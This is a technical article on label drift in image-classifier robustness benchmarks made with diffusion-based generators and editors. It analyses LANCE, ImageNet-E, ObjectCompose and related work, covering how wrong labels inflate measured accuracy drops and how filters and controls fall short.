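# Label drift in robustness benchmarks made with image generators and editors

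## How a generated test image comes to carry the wrong label

Label drift occurs when a generated test image no longer shows the object its label names but keeps the label. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that changes one detail of a photograph at a time to test whether an image classifier (software that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) still gives the right class. In one photograph, labeled "space bar", the program turned a typewriter into a stapler. Staplers have no space bar, but the edited picture kept its label in the test. The test therefore records an error when a classifier correctly finds no space bar in the picture.

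An out-of-class image is a generated image that no longer shows the class it is labelled with. How many features an object can lose and still belong to its class is partly a matter of judgement. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) gave the people checking their generated images three options: "class", "partly class" and "not class". The instructions listed a ladybug of the right size and shape but with no black dots as "partly class".

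### ImageNet and robustness benchmarks

Most of these tests start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into classes. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, vehicles and kitchen tools, with about 1.28 million photographs for training and another 50 per class for validation. Each class corresponds to an entry in WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and links each group to broader terms.

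A classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each class. Its answer counts as correct if the most probable class matches the image's label, and its accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Dünkel and colleagues list an accuracy of 80.2% on the ImageNet validation photographs for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

That figure holds for photographs that resemble the training photographs. A robustness benchmark measures how far accuracy falls when something about the pictures changes but the objects stay what they were, such as a dog placed in heavy snow or a bench in a swimming pool. This change is the intended shift. The drop in accuracy from ordinary pictures to changed ones is informative about the classifier only if the labels are still correct after the change.

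Older benchmarks had little trouble with label drift. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to existing photographs, which leaves the object in place. For ObjectNet, workers photographed real household objects in their own homes, in poses and settings that the organisers prescribed. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ObjectNet involved 5,982 workers, and gives the time and labour of such collection as a reason to use a generator instead. A generator can produce an image of a bench in a swimming pool from a prompt, but no real bench was photographed, so the builder of the benchmark cannot be certain that the image shows one.

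### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The generators in question are diffusion models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, set out the theory behind them. Training begins with real photographs, which the program mixes with random noise in many small steps:

noisy image = √s × photograph + √(1 − s) × noise

The number s starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, so that by the last step almost nothing of the photograph remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise added to an image. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it and repeats. After enough rounds, the picture is meant to resemble the training photographs without copying any of them.

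*Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) describes three parts of Stable Diffusion, the generator behind many of these benchmarks. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers and can convert such an array back into a picture. A denoising network works on the compressed array, which saves computation. A text encoder converts the prompt, the user's written description, into vectors that influence the network at every step. The program makes each noise estimate twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and amplifies the difference the prompt makes. The guidance scale sets the strength of this amplification. Its default in Stable Diffusion is 7.5, over 50 steps. When Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered it to 2.0, they got more varied pictures but also more unrealistic ones.

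In this procedure, the program never checks that the finished picture contains the object in the prompt. The prompt only makes some pictures more likely than others.

### Where the label comes from

The simplest way to make a test image is to write a prompt and have a generator draw the whole image. Zhang and colleagues filled in templates such as "A [category] in the [background]" to get prompts like "A backpack in the wheat field". They labelled each image with the category in its prompt, so the label records what the generator was asked to draw. They note that generators can produce images that do not match the category, and they had people check the images.

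Some requests fail because the class name is ambiguous. In ImageNet, "papillon" is a breed of toy spaniel, but it is also the French word for butterfly, and Sariyildiz and colleagues got butterflies when they prompted with the class name alone. *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion often treats "jay", a bird, as a person's name. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) points out that ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the machine and one for the bird.

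Better wording fixes much of this. When the prompt included the broader term "toy spaniel", the generator drew the papillons as dogs. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from their WordNet descriptions, and a classifier with ordinary ImageNet training scored 68.5% on them. Changing the descriptions of 105 classes raised the same classifier's score to 72.2%. The remaining gap to the 80.8% on real photographs is not all label drift. For example, ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels, while the generator draws other kinds of whiskey jug, which are unusual by ImageNet's standards but correctly labelled.

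Including a background in the prompt adds a further risk that the object will be missing from the image. Sariyildiz and colleagues combined classes with 365 kinds of scene and found that this happened in some pictures. They were making training data and accepted such pictures as useful randomness. These pictures are less acceptable in a test set, because a model that correctly identifies what a drifted picture shows is scored as wrong.

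An editing program starts with a real photograph whose label people have already checked. A diffusion model turns noise into pictures, so the program must first find noise from which the model would have produced that photograph. It does this by inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards from the picture to the noise. Running the steps forwards again with the same caption should give nearly the same photograph, and changing one word of the caption first gives an edited version. Small errors build up along the way, and the method that Prabhu and colleagues use corrects for them by adjusting the vector for the empty text at each step. It also reuses the original picture's attention maps, the numbers that link each word of the caption to regions of the image, so that the rest of the scene stays roughly in place.

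An edited picture keeps the label of its source photograph, which is correct as long as the edit doesn't remove the labelled object. In the stapler picture, the edit changed only the word "typewriter" and kept the class name, "space bar", but the space bar was part of the typewriter and disappeared with it.

Inpainting restricts the generator to one region of the picture. A mask, which is a map with 1 for every pixel of the object and 0 elsewhere, tells the program what to protect. Li and colleagues change backgrounds on this principle. At every denoising step the network proposes a new version of the picture, and the program then writes the object back over it, with noise added to match the current step:

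next image = mask × object + (1 − mask) × new background

When a generator replaces only the background, the label again comes from the source photograph. It is more reliable than in a free edit because the edit keeps the object's original pixels. It can still be wrong if the mask misses part of the object and the generator paints over that part, or if the generator places a second, more prominent object in the new background.

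### Four faults in a generated picture

Label drift is one of several ways a generated picture can spoil a measurement, and the others need different remedies. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish three in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. Given their prompt for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, the generator might draw a minivan on a dry street, which keeps the class but omits the intended shift. It might draw some other vehicle, which loses the class. Or it might produce a picture so implausible that it hardly resembles any real image. Only the loss of the class is label drift by definition, but an unrecognisable picture usually does not show its class either. The instructions of Dünkel and colleagues include, as rejected examples, a "sax" that nobody could identify as a saxophone and a "hammerhead"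 with none of the shark's features.

The fourth fault is the confounding shift, a term from *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023). They asked Stable Diffusion for plates with utensils and got plates that were almost always empty, whereas the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. The label "plate" is still correct, but if accuracy falls on these images, the cause may be the missing food rather than the utensils.

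These faults distort a score in different directions. An image that lacks the intended shift is usually easier to classify than it should be, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. An image that no longer shows its labeled class makes the classifier look less robust, because right answers are counted as errors. A confounding shift can lower or raise accuracy. The score may still fairly measure the effect of some change, but not the one the benchmark describes.

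Metzen and colleagues use a method that searches for combinations of conditions under which a classifier fails. They acknowledge that if most pictures generated for a combination do not show the intended class, the search will report a weakness where the classifier was right. They use only classes that should not overlap, so that the baseline risk (the error that even an ideal observer would make) stays negligible. But they see no reliable way to detect these false alarms without a trusted source for what each picture shows, such as a person who looks at it.

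### CLIP similarity as a stand-in for a human check

Looking at every picture is expensive when a benchmark runs to hundreds of thousands. The usual substitute is CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of pictures and captions to convert both into vectors, in such a way that a picture and its own caption end up pointing in similar directions. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors u and v:

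similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator sums the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A filter can compare a generated picture with a text such as "a photo of a dog", or compare the picture after a change with the picture before it, and Dünkel and colleagues do both.

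Raw similarity scores mean little without calibration. Vendrow and colleagues computed the similarity between each class caption and the real ImageNet photographs of that class, then set the threshold for generated images at the 20th percentile of those scores. About one in five real photographs would therefore fail the same check. The researchers set the thresholds for the shift itself by eye, and a similarity of 0.127 was enough for "in the grass".

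A CLIP filter can miss some wrong labels. The caption "a photo of a crane" fits both the bird and the machine, so a filter that uses it cannot distinguish between pictures of the two. Stable Diffusion also uses the same kind of text encoder as CLIP, so a word that leads the generator to produce the wrong object might lead the filter to accept it.

The model that filters the pictures should not be the one under test. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the valid pictures in a pool, and the builder keeps only the pictures it labels correctly. The classifier then scores 100% on the finished benchmark, because the filter has removed the valid pictures it misclassified along with the drifted ones. Filtering with a closely related model would cause the same problem to a lesser degree. For this reason Dünkel and colleagues, who test ImageNet-trained classifiers, used no ImageNet-trained models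 in their final filter. They combined CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

They also tested CLIP and DINOv2 models, and the results show how hard it is to keep the two roles apart. Every model in their table with an average accuracy drop of two points or less belongs to one of those two families. These models may simply be robust, since both families learned from very large collections. Some of the advantage could equally come from a filter that kept the pictures on which such models do well, and the table alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

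### What drift does to a score

The effect of drift on accuracy follows from simple counting. Let r be the share of drifted pictures in a benchmark of N pictures. There are (1 − r) × N valid pictures and r × N drifted ones. The classifier gets some fraction of each group "correct", meaning that its answer matches the label. Add the correct answers in both groups, divide by N, and the result is:

measured accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy on valid images + r × accuracy on drifted images

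Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on valid images, and 5% of the images in a benchmark have drifted. Accuracy on the drifted images will be low but perhaps not zero, since a classifier sometimes gives the old label anyway. If it is 10%, the measured accuracy is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10% = 76.5%. If the classifier also scores 80% on ordinary photographs, the benchmark shows a drop of 3.5 points even though the intended shift did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

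In general the false drop is r times the difference between the two accuracies. With 80% and 10% it grows as follows:

| Drifted share r | Measured accuracy | False drop | Highest score for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 0.7 points | 99% |
| 5% | 76.5% | 3.5 points | 95% |
| 10% | 73.0% | 7.0 points | 90% |
| 20% | 66.0% | 14.0 points | 80% |

A drop of 3.5 points is large for this field. The classifiers tested by Dünkel and colleagues lost between about one and six points on average over all strengths of shift, so drift in one picture out of twenty could by itself produce a drop as large as a typical finding. They also plotted ResNet-50's accuracy with and without the drifted pictures, and it was markedly lower when those pictures were included.

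Drift can change how models rank, because it may not affect them all equally. A classifier is marked correct on a drifted image when it gives a label that the picture does not support, for instance because it relies on the background. Suppose that r is 5%, and that one model has 80% accuracy on valid images and 0% on drifted ones, while another has 79.5% and 20%. The first scores 76.0% overall and the second about 76.5%, so the model that is less accurate on valid images ranks higher.

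Given r and the measured accuracy, one can calculate only a range for the accuracy on valid images, because the accuracy on drifted images is usually unknown. If the measured accuracy is 76.5% and r is 5%, the accuracy on valid images could be anywhere from 75.3%, if the classifier matched the label on every drifted image, to 80.5%, if it matched none of them.

The last column of the table follows from the same equation. A perfect model classifies every valid image correctly. It never reports an object that is absent, so its benchmark accuracy on drifted images is zero. Its overall score is therefore 1 − r, or 95% with 5% drift. A model can score higher only by assigning labels to images that do not show the labelled object.

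## Editing photographs through a rewritten caption (LANCE)

LANCE, the program behind the stapler picture, writes a caption for a photograph, changes one element of the caption and edits the photograph to match. It is a useful case for this calculation because Prabhu and colleagues published both the accuracy of four classifiers on the edited pictures and an estimate of how often the original label no longer fits. The classifiers lost between 4 and 8 points of accuracy on these pictures.

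The photographs come from the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet, which include dog sled, ski, hockey puck, seat belt, swimming cap, miniskirt and space bar. Classifiers rely heavily on the object's surroundings for these classes, which makes them suitable for testing how much a classifier depends on context. But they are awkward to edit. Many of the objects are worn by someone or are part of something larger, so an edit to the swimmer or the keyboard can also remove the cap or the space bar.

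### Rewriting the caption

BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures in words, receives the photograph and its label and writes a caption of at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the caption. Prabhu and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, and trained it further on about 600 example edits from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turbo. Each example changed the subject of the sentence, its object, an adjective, the background or the domain (the kind of picture, such as a photo, painting or sculpture).

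The trained model sometimes changes the words in the caption that name the class. For the caption "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table", one of its subject edits replaced the puck with a basketball. A filter therefore compares each edit with the class name using Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. The filter discards the edit if the similarity is 0.5 or higher. It also discards edits whose new wording means nearly the same as the old, since they would not change the picture.

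To test the filter, Prabhu and colleagues marked by hand which of 500 edited captions it should remove. Of the captions the filter removed, 97.2% were marked for removal (its precision), and it removed 98.4% of all those marked (its recall). At these rates, even if half of all captions needed to be removed, only about 1.6% of those that passed the filter would be ones it should have caught.

Most of the misses were subject and object edits that changed the label by accident. One edit turned the typewriter in a "space bar" photograph into a painting. The filter missed it because it protects only the class name and words close to it in meaning, and "painting" is not close to "space bar". The filter has no information about what the labelled object is attached to.

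### Editing the picture to match

The program now has a photograph, its caption and a changed caption. The editing method is prompt-to-prompt, which Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, developed for pictures that a diffusion model had itself generated. It works on the attention maps between words and regions, known as cross-attention maps. At every denoising step the network computes

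M = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d)

where Q holds one vector for each region of the picture, K holds one for each word, and d is the length of these vectors. The softmax turns the products into weights that add up to 1 for each region. The network then multiplies M by a third set of vectors, V, which carry the content of the words. Roughly speaking, M decides where a word takes effect and V decides what appears there.

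Hertz and colleagues run the generator twice from the same noise, once with each caption. In the second run, they replace the new attention maps M with those from the first run but keep the new values V. When they changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" this way, the pumpkin cake kept the lemon cake's shape and position. Without the copied maps, the same change of wording gave a completely different picture.

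Copying the maps at every step can preserve too much of the original picture. In one example, a bicycle that should have become a car stayed a bicycle under full copying. The method therefore stops copying after a chosen step so that later steps can change the shape. LANCE copies the cross-attention maps for 80% of the steps. It also copies self-attention maps, which link regions of the picture to one another, and tries six settings for these, from 40% to 90% of the steps, because changing a background requires less copying than changing a colour.

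A real photograph needs inversion first, and simple inversion fails here because of guidance. With w for the guidance scale, the generator combines its two noise estimates as follows:

combined estimate = w × estimate with caption + (1 − w) × estimate with empty text

At the default of 7.5 the weights are 7.5 and −6.5, so small errors from the inversion grow quickly. LANCE's correction for them is null-text inversion, which Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, proposed. They first invert the photograph with w = 1 and record the noisy picture at each step. Then they run the generator forwards with w = 7.5, and at each step they adjust the vector for the empty text to minimise

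‖recorded noisy picture − noisy picture the generator produces‖²

The method leaves the network and the caption's vectors unchanged, so changes to the caption still have their normal effect. Mokady and colleagues describe the reconstructions as near-perfect, and one inversion can be reused for any number of edits to the same photograph. The method is slow, but *Negative Prompt Inversion* (Miyake, 2025) reports reconstructions of visually equal quality at more than 30 times the speed.

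None of this confines an edit to the thing the changed word names. Hertz and colleagues list the low resolution of the attention maps as a limitation, and a hockey puck may be smaller than one cell of such a map. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adds that a word often gets high attention in unrelated regions, which spoils the edit there. A mask around the labelled object would help, but the code page of the Hoffman Lab at Georgia Tech, which develops LANCE, lists masked editing only as a planned feature.

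### What the CLIP checks measure

To choose among the six versions of an edit, and to throw out bad ones, the program uses CLIP directional similarity. This score compares the change in the picture with the change in the caption. Let ΔI be the CLIP vector of the edited picture minus that of the original, and ΔT the vector of the edited caption minus that of the original caption. Then

directional similarity = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| × |ΔT|)

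It is 1 if picture and caption moved in the same direction and −1 if they moved in opposite directions.

The formula comes from *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), which used it to retrain image generators, for example from dogs to cats. Retraining needed a quantity that falls as the result improves, so they minimised 1 minus the similarity. Prabhu and colleagues also print the formula with the "1 −", but their algorithm keeps an edit when the value is above 0.2. Taken literally, this rule would keep pictures that changed in the wrong direction and discard the best ones. The "1 −" is probably a slip, because they took the threshold from the filter that *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, 2023) applied to training data, where it is a minimum for the plain cosine. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey that calls this score arguably the most important in its field, also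 defines it as the plain cosine.

A cosine of 0.2 is a lenient requirement, since it allows an angle of up to 78 degrees between the two changes. LANCE's captions have at least 20 words, and this length may also make the score less precise. *Instruct-CLIP* (2025) cites the irrelevant information in long captions as a reason to use short edit instructions instead.

The larger problem for label drift is that the formula does not include the label. When a typewriter becomes a stapler in both the caption and the picture, ΔI and ΔT agree and the score is high, and it rises as the typewriter disappears more completely. The program's final check, that the picture must be closer to the new caption than to the old one, also favours replacing the typewriter. Both checks are good at finding edits that did not happen, but not edits that changed the label.

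### The drop in accuracy, and what the raters saw

Prabhu and colleagues ended up with 781 edited pictures. On these they tested ResNet-50, two newer ImageNet-trained classifiers (ViT-B and ConvNeXt), and CLIP used as a classifier. They also tested the classifiers on reconstructions, which the program made by inverting photographs and regenerating them with the caption unchanged, and on random edits, for which another language model replaced one arbitrary word of the caption.

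| Classifier | Photographs | Reconstructions | Random edits | LANCE edits | Drop with LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% | 5.85 points |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% | 6.42 points |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% | 4.24 points |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% | 7.98 points |

The drop is the average over all photographs minus the average over all edits, and the two sets have different mixes of classes. The program produced many more usable edits for "swimming cap" than for "hockey puck", and the "swimming cap" edits were among the hardest for every classifier. Part of the drop could therefore come from this difference. Weighting each photograph by the number of edits made from it would fix this.

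In the human study, 15 people from outside the project rated 50 edited pictures, ten for each type of edit. They judged, among other things, whether the original label was still plausible, and the overall label-consistency rate was 95%. The table also gives the recall of the caption filter and the raters' scores for how well each picture matched the intended edit.

| Edit type | Caption filter recall | Edit success (1 to 5) | Label consistency |
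|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 97.0% | 3.8 | 97% |
| Object | 96.0% | 3.6 | 94% |
| Adjective | 98.9% | 4.1 | 99% |
| Domain | 100% | 3.7 | 93% |
| Background | 100% | 3.3 | 93% |

The filter missed no bad captions among the domain and background edits, yet these two types have the lowest label consistency. This suggests that the labels were lost when the image was edited, not when the caption was rewritten. Prabhu and colleagues note that background edits sometimes altered the wrong region. They also found that background edits affected the classifiers' confidence most, followed by domain edits. So the edits that affected classifiers most were also the ones whose labels people doubted most often. I would not conclude much from this, because there are only ten pictures per type, and a single picture that every rater rejects lowers a type's label consistency by 10 points.

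Some of the failures Prabhu and colleagues describe are harder to classify than the stapler. One edit turned a black howler monkey purple. They count this edit as incompatible with the label because howler monkeys are almost always black or red, but many people would still call the animal a howler monkey. In another picture's caption, "woman" became "middle-aged woman", and the generator changed her clothes along with her age. The picture's label was "miniskirt", so the edit is a confounding shift if she still wears one and label drift if she doesn't.

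### How much of the drop lost labels could explain

Suppose 5% of the edited images no longer showed their labeled class, a classifier is always marked wrong on those, and the intended shifts did no harm. ResNet-50 would then lose 5% of 79.86, or about 4.0 points. It actually lost 5.85, so the missing classes would account for roughly two thirds of its drop.

| Classifier | Drop with LANCE | False drop if 5% drifted | Drift that would cover the whole drop |
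|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 points | 4.0 points | 7.3% |
| ViT-B | 6.42 points | 4.3 points | 7.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.24 points | 4.3 points | 5.0% |
| CLIP | 7.98 points | 2.8 points | 14.2% |

ConvNeXt's drop would disappear. The study reports an overall consistency of 95%, plus or minus 4 points. At the lower end, where 9% of labels are lost, the drops of ResNet-50 and ViT-B would disappear too.

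Fifty pictures are too few to show which of these cases is the real one. A 5% loss corresponds to two or three pictures. If exactly three of the 50 had drifted, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for the share among all edits would run from about 2% to 16%, or from 1.7 to 13 false points for ResNet-50. More raters would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the number of pictures. The raters also did not judge the unedited photographs. Some ImageNet labels are doubtful to begin with, so some of the 5% may have been doubtful before editing. The true share could also be higher than 5%, because "still plausible" is a generous standard that a barely recognisable object could meet.

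The assumption that classifiers always fail on drifted pictures is especially questionable for these classes, because a classifier may still predict "dog sled" from the dogs and snow when the sled is gone. If ResNet-50 predicted the old label for one in five drifted pictures, the false drop at 5% drift would be 3.0 points instead of 4.0.

Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the classifier's five most probable classes, gives some further evidence about how many pictures drifted. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 95.83% to 92.96%. If 5% of the pictures had drifted and the missing class never appeared in the top five, it would have fallen by 4.8 points. So, assuming that the valid edits were no easier than the photographs, either fewer than 5% drifted or ResNet-50 still listed the missing class in its top five for at least 38% of the drifted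 pictures. With 9% drift, that share would have to be nearly two thirds. A share that high is possible for classes so closely tied to their surroundings, but the higher drift estimates are less likely because they require it.

CLIP's result is also evidence that drift is not the whole explanation. CLIP had the fewest correct answers to lose, so drift alone should have lowered its accuracy the least of the four classifiers, but its accuracy fell the most. Some of the sensitivity that Prabhu and colleagues report is probably real, though its size is much less certain than figures with two decimal places suggest.

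### What the reconstructions rule out

Generator artifacts are the other possible cause of a false drop. Prabhu and colleagues test for them with reconstructions, which are photographs that have been inverted and regenerated. Accuracy on the reconstructions did not change for ResNet-50 or ViT-B, and it fell by 0.2 points for ConvNeXt and 0.4 for CLIP. They conclude that the image generation process is not responsible for the loss of accuracy on the edited images.

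The control does not fully support that conclusion. Null-text inversion adjusts the empty-text vectors until the original caption reproduces the original photograph. When the caption changes, it reuses those vectors but has no target image for correcting the errors that build up. Copying attention maps from one caption's run to another also affects the image only when the captions differ. A reconstruction from the original caption therefore cannot reveal whether a new background has damaged the sled's outline.

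The distance between the sets of pictures supports the same conclusion. Prabhu and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two image collections as a neural network represents them and is 0 for identical collections. The FID from the original photographs is 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the LANCE edits. Much of the difference must be intended, since a thunderstorm changes a picture's statistics even if the generator renders it perfectly. But the reconstructions are a control only for the smaller change, and FID cannot separate the requested part of the larger change from the unrequested part.

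The random edits are a fairer comparison because they also went through the editing step, and their FID of 51.6 is almost as high as LANCE's. ResNet-50 lost only 1.0 point on them and ConvNeXt gained 0.4, so heavy editing by itself seems to do little damage to these two classifiers. ViT-B lost 3.5 points and CLIP lost 6.1, more than half of their drops under LANCE. Random edits also involve a requested change, however, so as before, these losses could come from that change, a lost label or an artifact.

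Running the whole process with a null edit would separate the artifacts from the other two. The program could replace "photo" with "picture" in the caption, which calls for no visible change, and still run every step, including the copying of attention maps. LANCE has already made similar edits by accident, and Prabhu and colleagues list meaningless ones, such as "photo" to "video", among its failures. Accuracy on a few hundred such images would be better evidence about the editing step than the reconstructions are.

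### Text-guided corruptions without a label check

Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023) built a benchmark with the same editing method in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*. They argued that it needs no manual labelling because diffusion models can edit a picture and preserve what it shows. They wrote fixed prompts by hand, such as "A pencil drawing of a [class]" or "A [class] on the moon", so the class name always stays in the caption. They also matched prompts to groups of classes, so that a tool could become metal but an animal could not.

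Scores fell far more between 1,000 ImageNet photographs and their edited versions than they did with LANCE. ResNet-50 scored 73.3% on the original photographs. On the edited versions, it scored 60.7% with new contexts, 58.1% with altered weather, 55.0% with new colours, 50.3% with new textures and 40.0% on drawings.

Mofayezi and Medghalchi report no check of the labels, by people or by a model, and no reconstruction control. They say that when the generator cannot carry out a prompt, it does not damage the picture or turn it into a different one, but they give no measurement of this. LANCE's human study gives reason for doubt, because raters rejected about 7% of the labels after background and domain edits, even though LANCE used the same editing method, also kept the class name in the caption, and removed poor results with several automatic filters. If 7% of the labels were wrong here,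 ResNet-50's accuracy would fall by about 5 points. That is two fifths of its drop in new contexts, but less than a sixth of its drop on drawings.

Drift is less likely to distort the comparison between classifiers. ConvNeXt-B scores 82.1% on the photographs and 72.4% on the versions edited to show new contexts, while Swin-B, a transformer, scores 82.5% and 66.5%. Both were tested on the same pictures, including the drifted ones, so drift could produce the 6-point gap only if ConvNeXt-B named objects that were no longer in the picture much more often than Swin-B did.

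Label drift could explain ResNet-50's whole drop on drawings only if about 45% of the drawings had lost their class. That seems very unlikely, but the published accuracies do not rule it out. The best classifier on the drawings, a ResNeXt-101, gave the expected label for 53.2% of them, so up to 47% might show something else. A study of 50 pictures would be large enough to settle the matter for the drawings, though not for LANCE. If raters rejected five of 50 drawings, the same kind of interval would have an upper limit of about 21%, and most of the drop would need another explanation.

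## Replacing the background and keeping the object's pixels (ImageNet-E and ObjectCompose)

Unlike LANCE, ImageNet-E uses a mask to keep the labelled object's own pixels. Li and colleagues built it from 4,352 photographs of 373 animal classes, using masks from an existing dataset, ImageNet-S. They made 11 edited versions of each photograph, for a total of 47,872 pictures.

They chose animals because animals more often appear in nature without cluttered backgrounds, and they left out classes such as "stove" and "mortarboard". The generator also handled people badly, so pictures with people in them looked strange as a whole, although the labelled object remained.

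### How ImageNet-E edits a photograph

To change a background, the program adds noise to the photograph and removes it again over 50 steps. At each step it estimates what the finished picture will look like and computes its complexity:

complexity = sum of |amplitude| over all frequencies

The amplitudes come from a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The program nudges the picture towards more or less complexity, and a number λ sets the direction and strength. A λ of −20 gives a plainer background and 20 a busier one. The program then uses the mask to put the object back before the next step.

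The other two kinds of new background are adversarial and random. For an adversarial background, the program edits the background to increase a classifier's error on the correct label, instead of editing it to change its complexity. For a random background, the program uses the background of another ImageNet photograph.

Edits of size, position and direction begin by erasing the animal and filling the hole by inpainting. The program then moves the animal's pixels. To resize the animal by a factor s, it computes

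new x = s × old x + (1 − s) × x of the animal's centre

and does the same for y, so the animal shrinks or grows around its own centre. Another 25 denoising steps blend the animal into the filled background. The blending matters, because plain pasting gave an FID of 50.64 and blending lowered it to 32.59.

### The drops in accuracy, and a null edit to subtract

Li and colleagues tested 16 models and report an average drop of 9.23 points for the busier background, which they describe as a small change. The 16 rows of their table average 9.15, however, and the last column below gives the averages calculated from those rows.

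| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Mean of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null edit (λ = 0) | 1.97 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| Plainer background | 7.30 | 3.75 | 6.53 |
| Busier background | 13.35 | 4.86 | 9.15 |
| Random background | 13.34 | 6.04 | 12.19 |
| Adversarial background | 29.92 | 16.49 | 27.75 |
| Animal as large as possible | 2.71 | 0.99 | 2.38 |
| Animal at 10% of the pixels | 7.25 | 2.25 | 6.01 |
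| Animal at 8% | 10.51 | 3.36 | 8.82 |
| Animal at 5% | 21.26 | 9.47 | 18.21 |
| Animal at 5%, random position | 26.46 | 12.40 | 22.32 |
| Random rotation | 25.12 | 13.01 | 18.27 |

In the null edit, the program adds the noise, removes it and writes the animal back at every step, but does not nudge the background in any direction. The accuracy lost here is the cost of the process alone. This control is stricter than LANCE's reconstructions, because LANCE first adjusts its generator until it reproduces the original photograph. Li and colleagues call the loss negligible beside the effect of the edits and do not subtract it. Subtracting it gives:

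| Model | Busier background | Null edit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.35 | 1.97 | 11.38 |
| ViT-B | 8.43 | 0.83 | 7.60 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4.86 | 0.69 | 4.17 |
| CLIP | 15.28 | 4.88 | 10.40 |
| Mean of 16 | 9.15 | 1.56 | 7.59 |

On average, the process accounts for about a sixth of the accuracy drop, so most of the drop remains after subtracting its effect. The share varies between models and is nearly a third for CLIP, which loses more accuracy than ResNet-50 before the subtraction but less after it. With the plainer background, where the drops are smaller, the process accounts for about a quarter of the average drop.

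The remainder may still contain some artifacts, because steering can leave traces that a run without steering lacks. When Li and colleagues steered only the high frequencies, the backgrounds became noisy instead of richly textured, so they chose to steer all frequencies.

The null edit also doesn't control for the effects of editing in the size, position and direction tests, because it skips the erasing and inpainting. The edit that makes the animal as large as possible includes those steps and lowers accuracy by only 2.38 points on average. However, the enlarged animal mostly covers the filled hole, while an animal shrunk to 5% of the image leaves it exposed. A better control would leave the animal where it was and fill a hole of the same size elsewhere in the background.

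### ObjectCompose: backgrounds from a text prompt

ImageNet-E can make a background busier but cannot produce a specified one. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) added this control and automated the masks. FastSAM, a fast version of a model that outlines objects on request, takes the photograph and the class name and returns a mask. BLIP-2 writes a caption, and then a version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting redraws everything outside the mask to match a prompt.

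The prompt can be the class name, the BLIP-2 caption, a colour ("a vivid red background") or a texture. To make adversarial backgrounds, the program starts from the caption and adjusts both the half-finished picture and the prompt's vectors for 30 rounds to increase ResNet-50's error.

Malik and colleagues did most of their filtering before editing any images. They began with 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that an ensemble of seven classifiers usually got right. They removed those without a clear boundary between object and background, which left 15,000, and then kept the 5,505 with the most accurate masks. They used 1,000 of these to compare their backgrounds with those of ImageNet-E and LANCE. The accuracies are averages over seven ImageNet-trained classifiers.

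| Background | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.71% | |
| ImageNet-E, busier | 95.19% | 2.52 |
| ImageNet-E, adversarial | 90.21% | 7.50 |
| LANCE | 85.38% | 12.33 |
| Class name | 94.70% | 3.01 |
| Caption | 91.08% | 6.63 |
| Colour | 83.37% | 14.34 |
| Texture | 81.55% | 16.16 |
| Adversarial | 21.65% | 76.06 |

ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds lower ResNet-50's accuracy by only 3.1 points here, compared with 13.35 on the animal photographs. The editing method and its setting are the same, so the difference must come largely from the photographs and their masks. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of how a kind of background affects accuracy unless the photographs are also the same.

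Two choices make the drops for colour and texture look larger. Malik and colleagues tried four prompts for each and reported the one with the lowest accuracy. On the full set of 5,505 photographs, accuracy ranged from 88.96% to 80.23% across the texture prompts. Malik and colleagues also used the seven classifiers in the table to help select the photographs. Some photographs probably passed that selection by a narrow margin, and almost any redrawing would cause the classifiers to get a few of those wrong.

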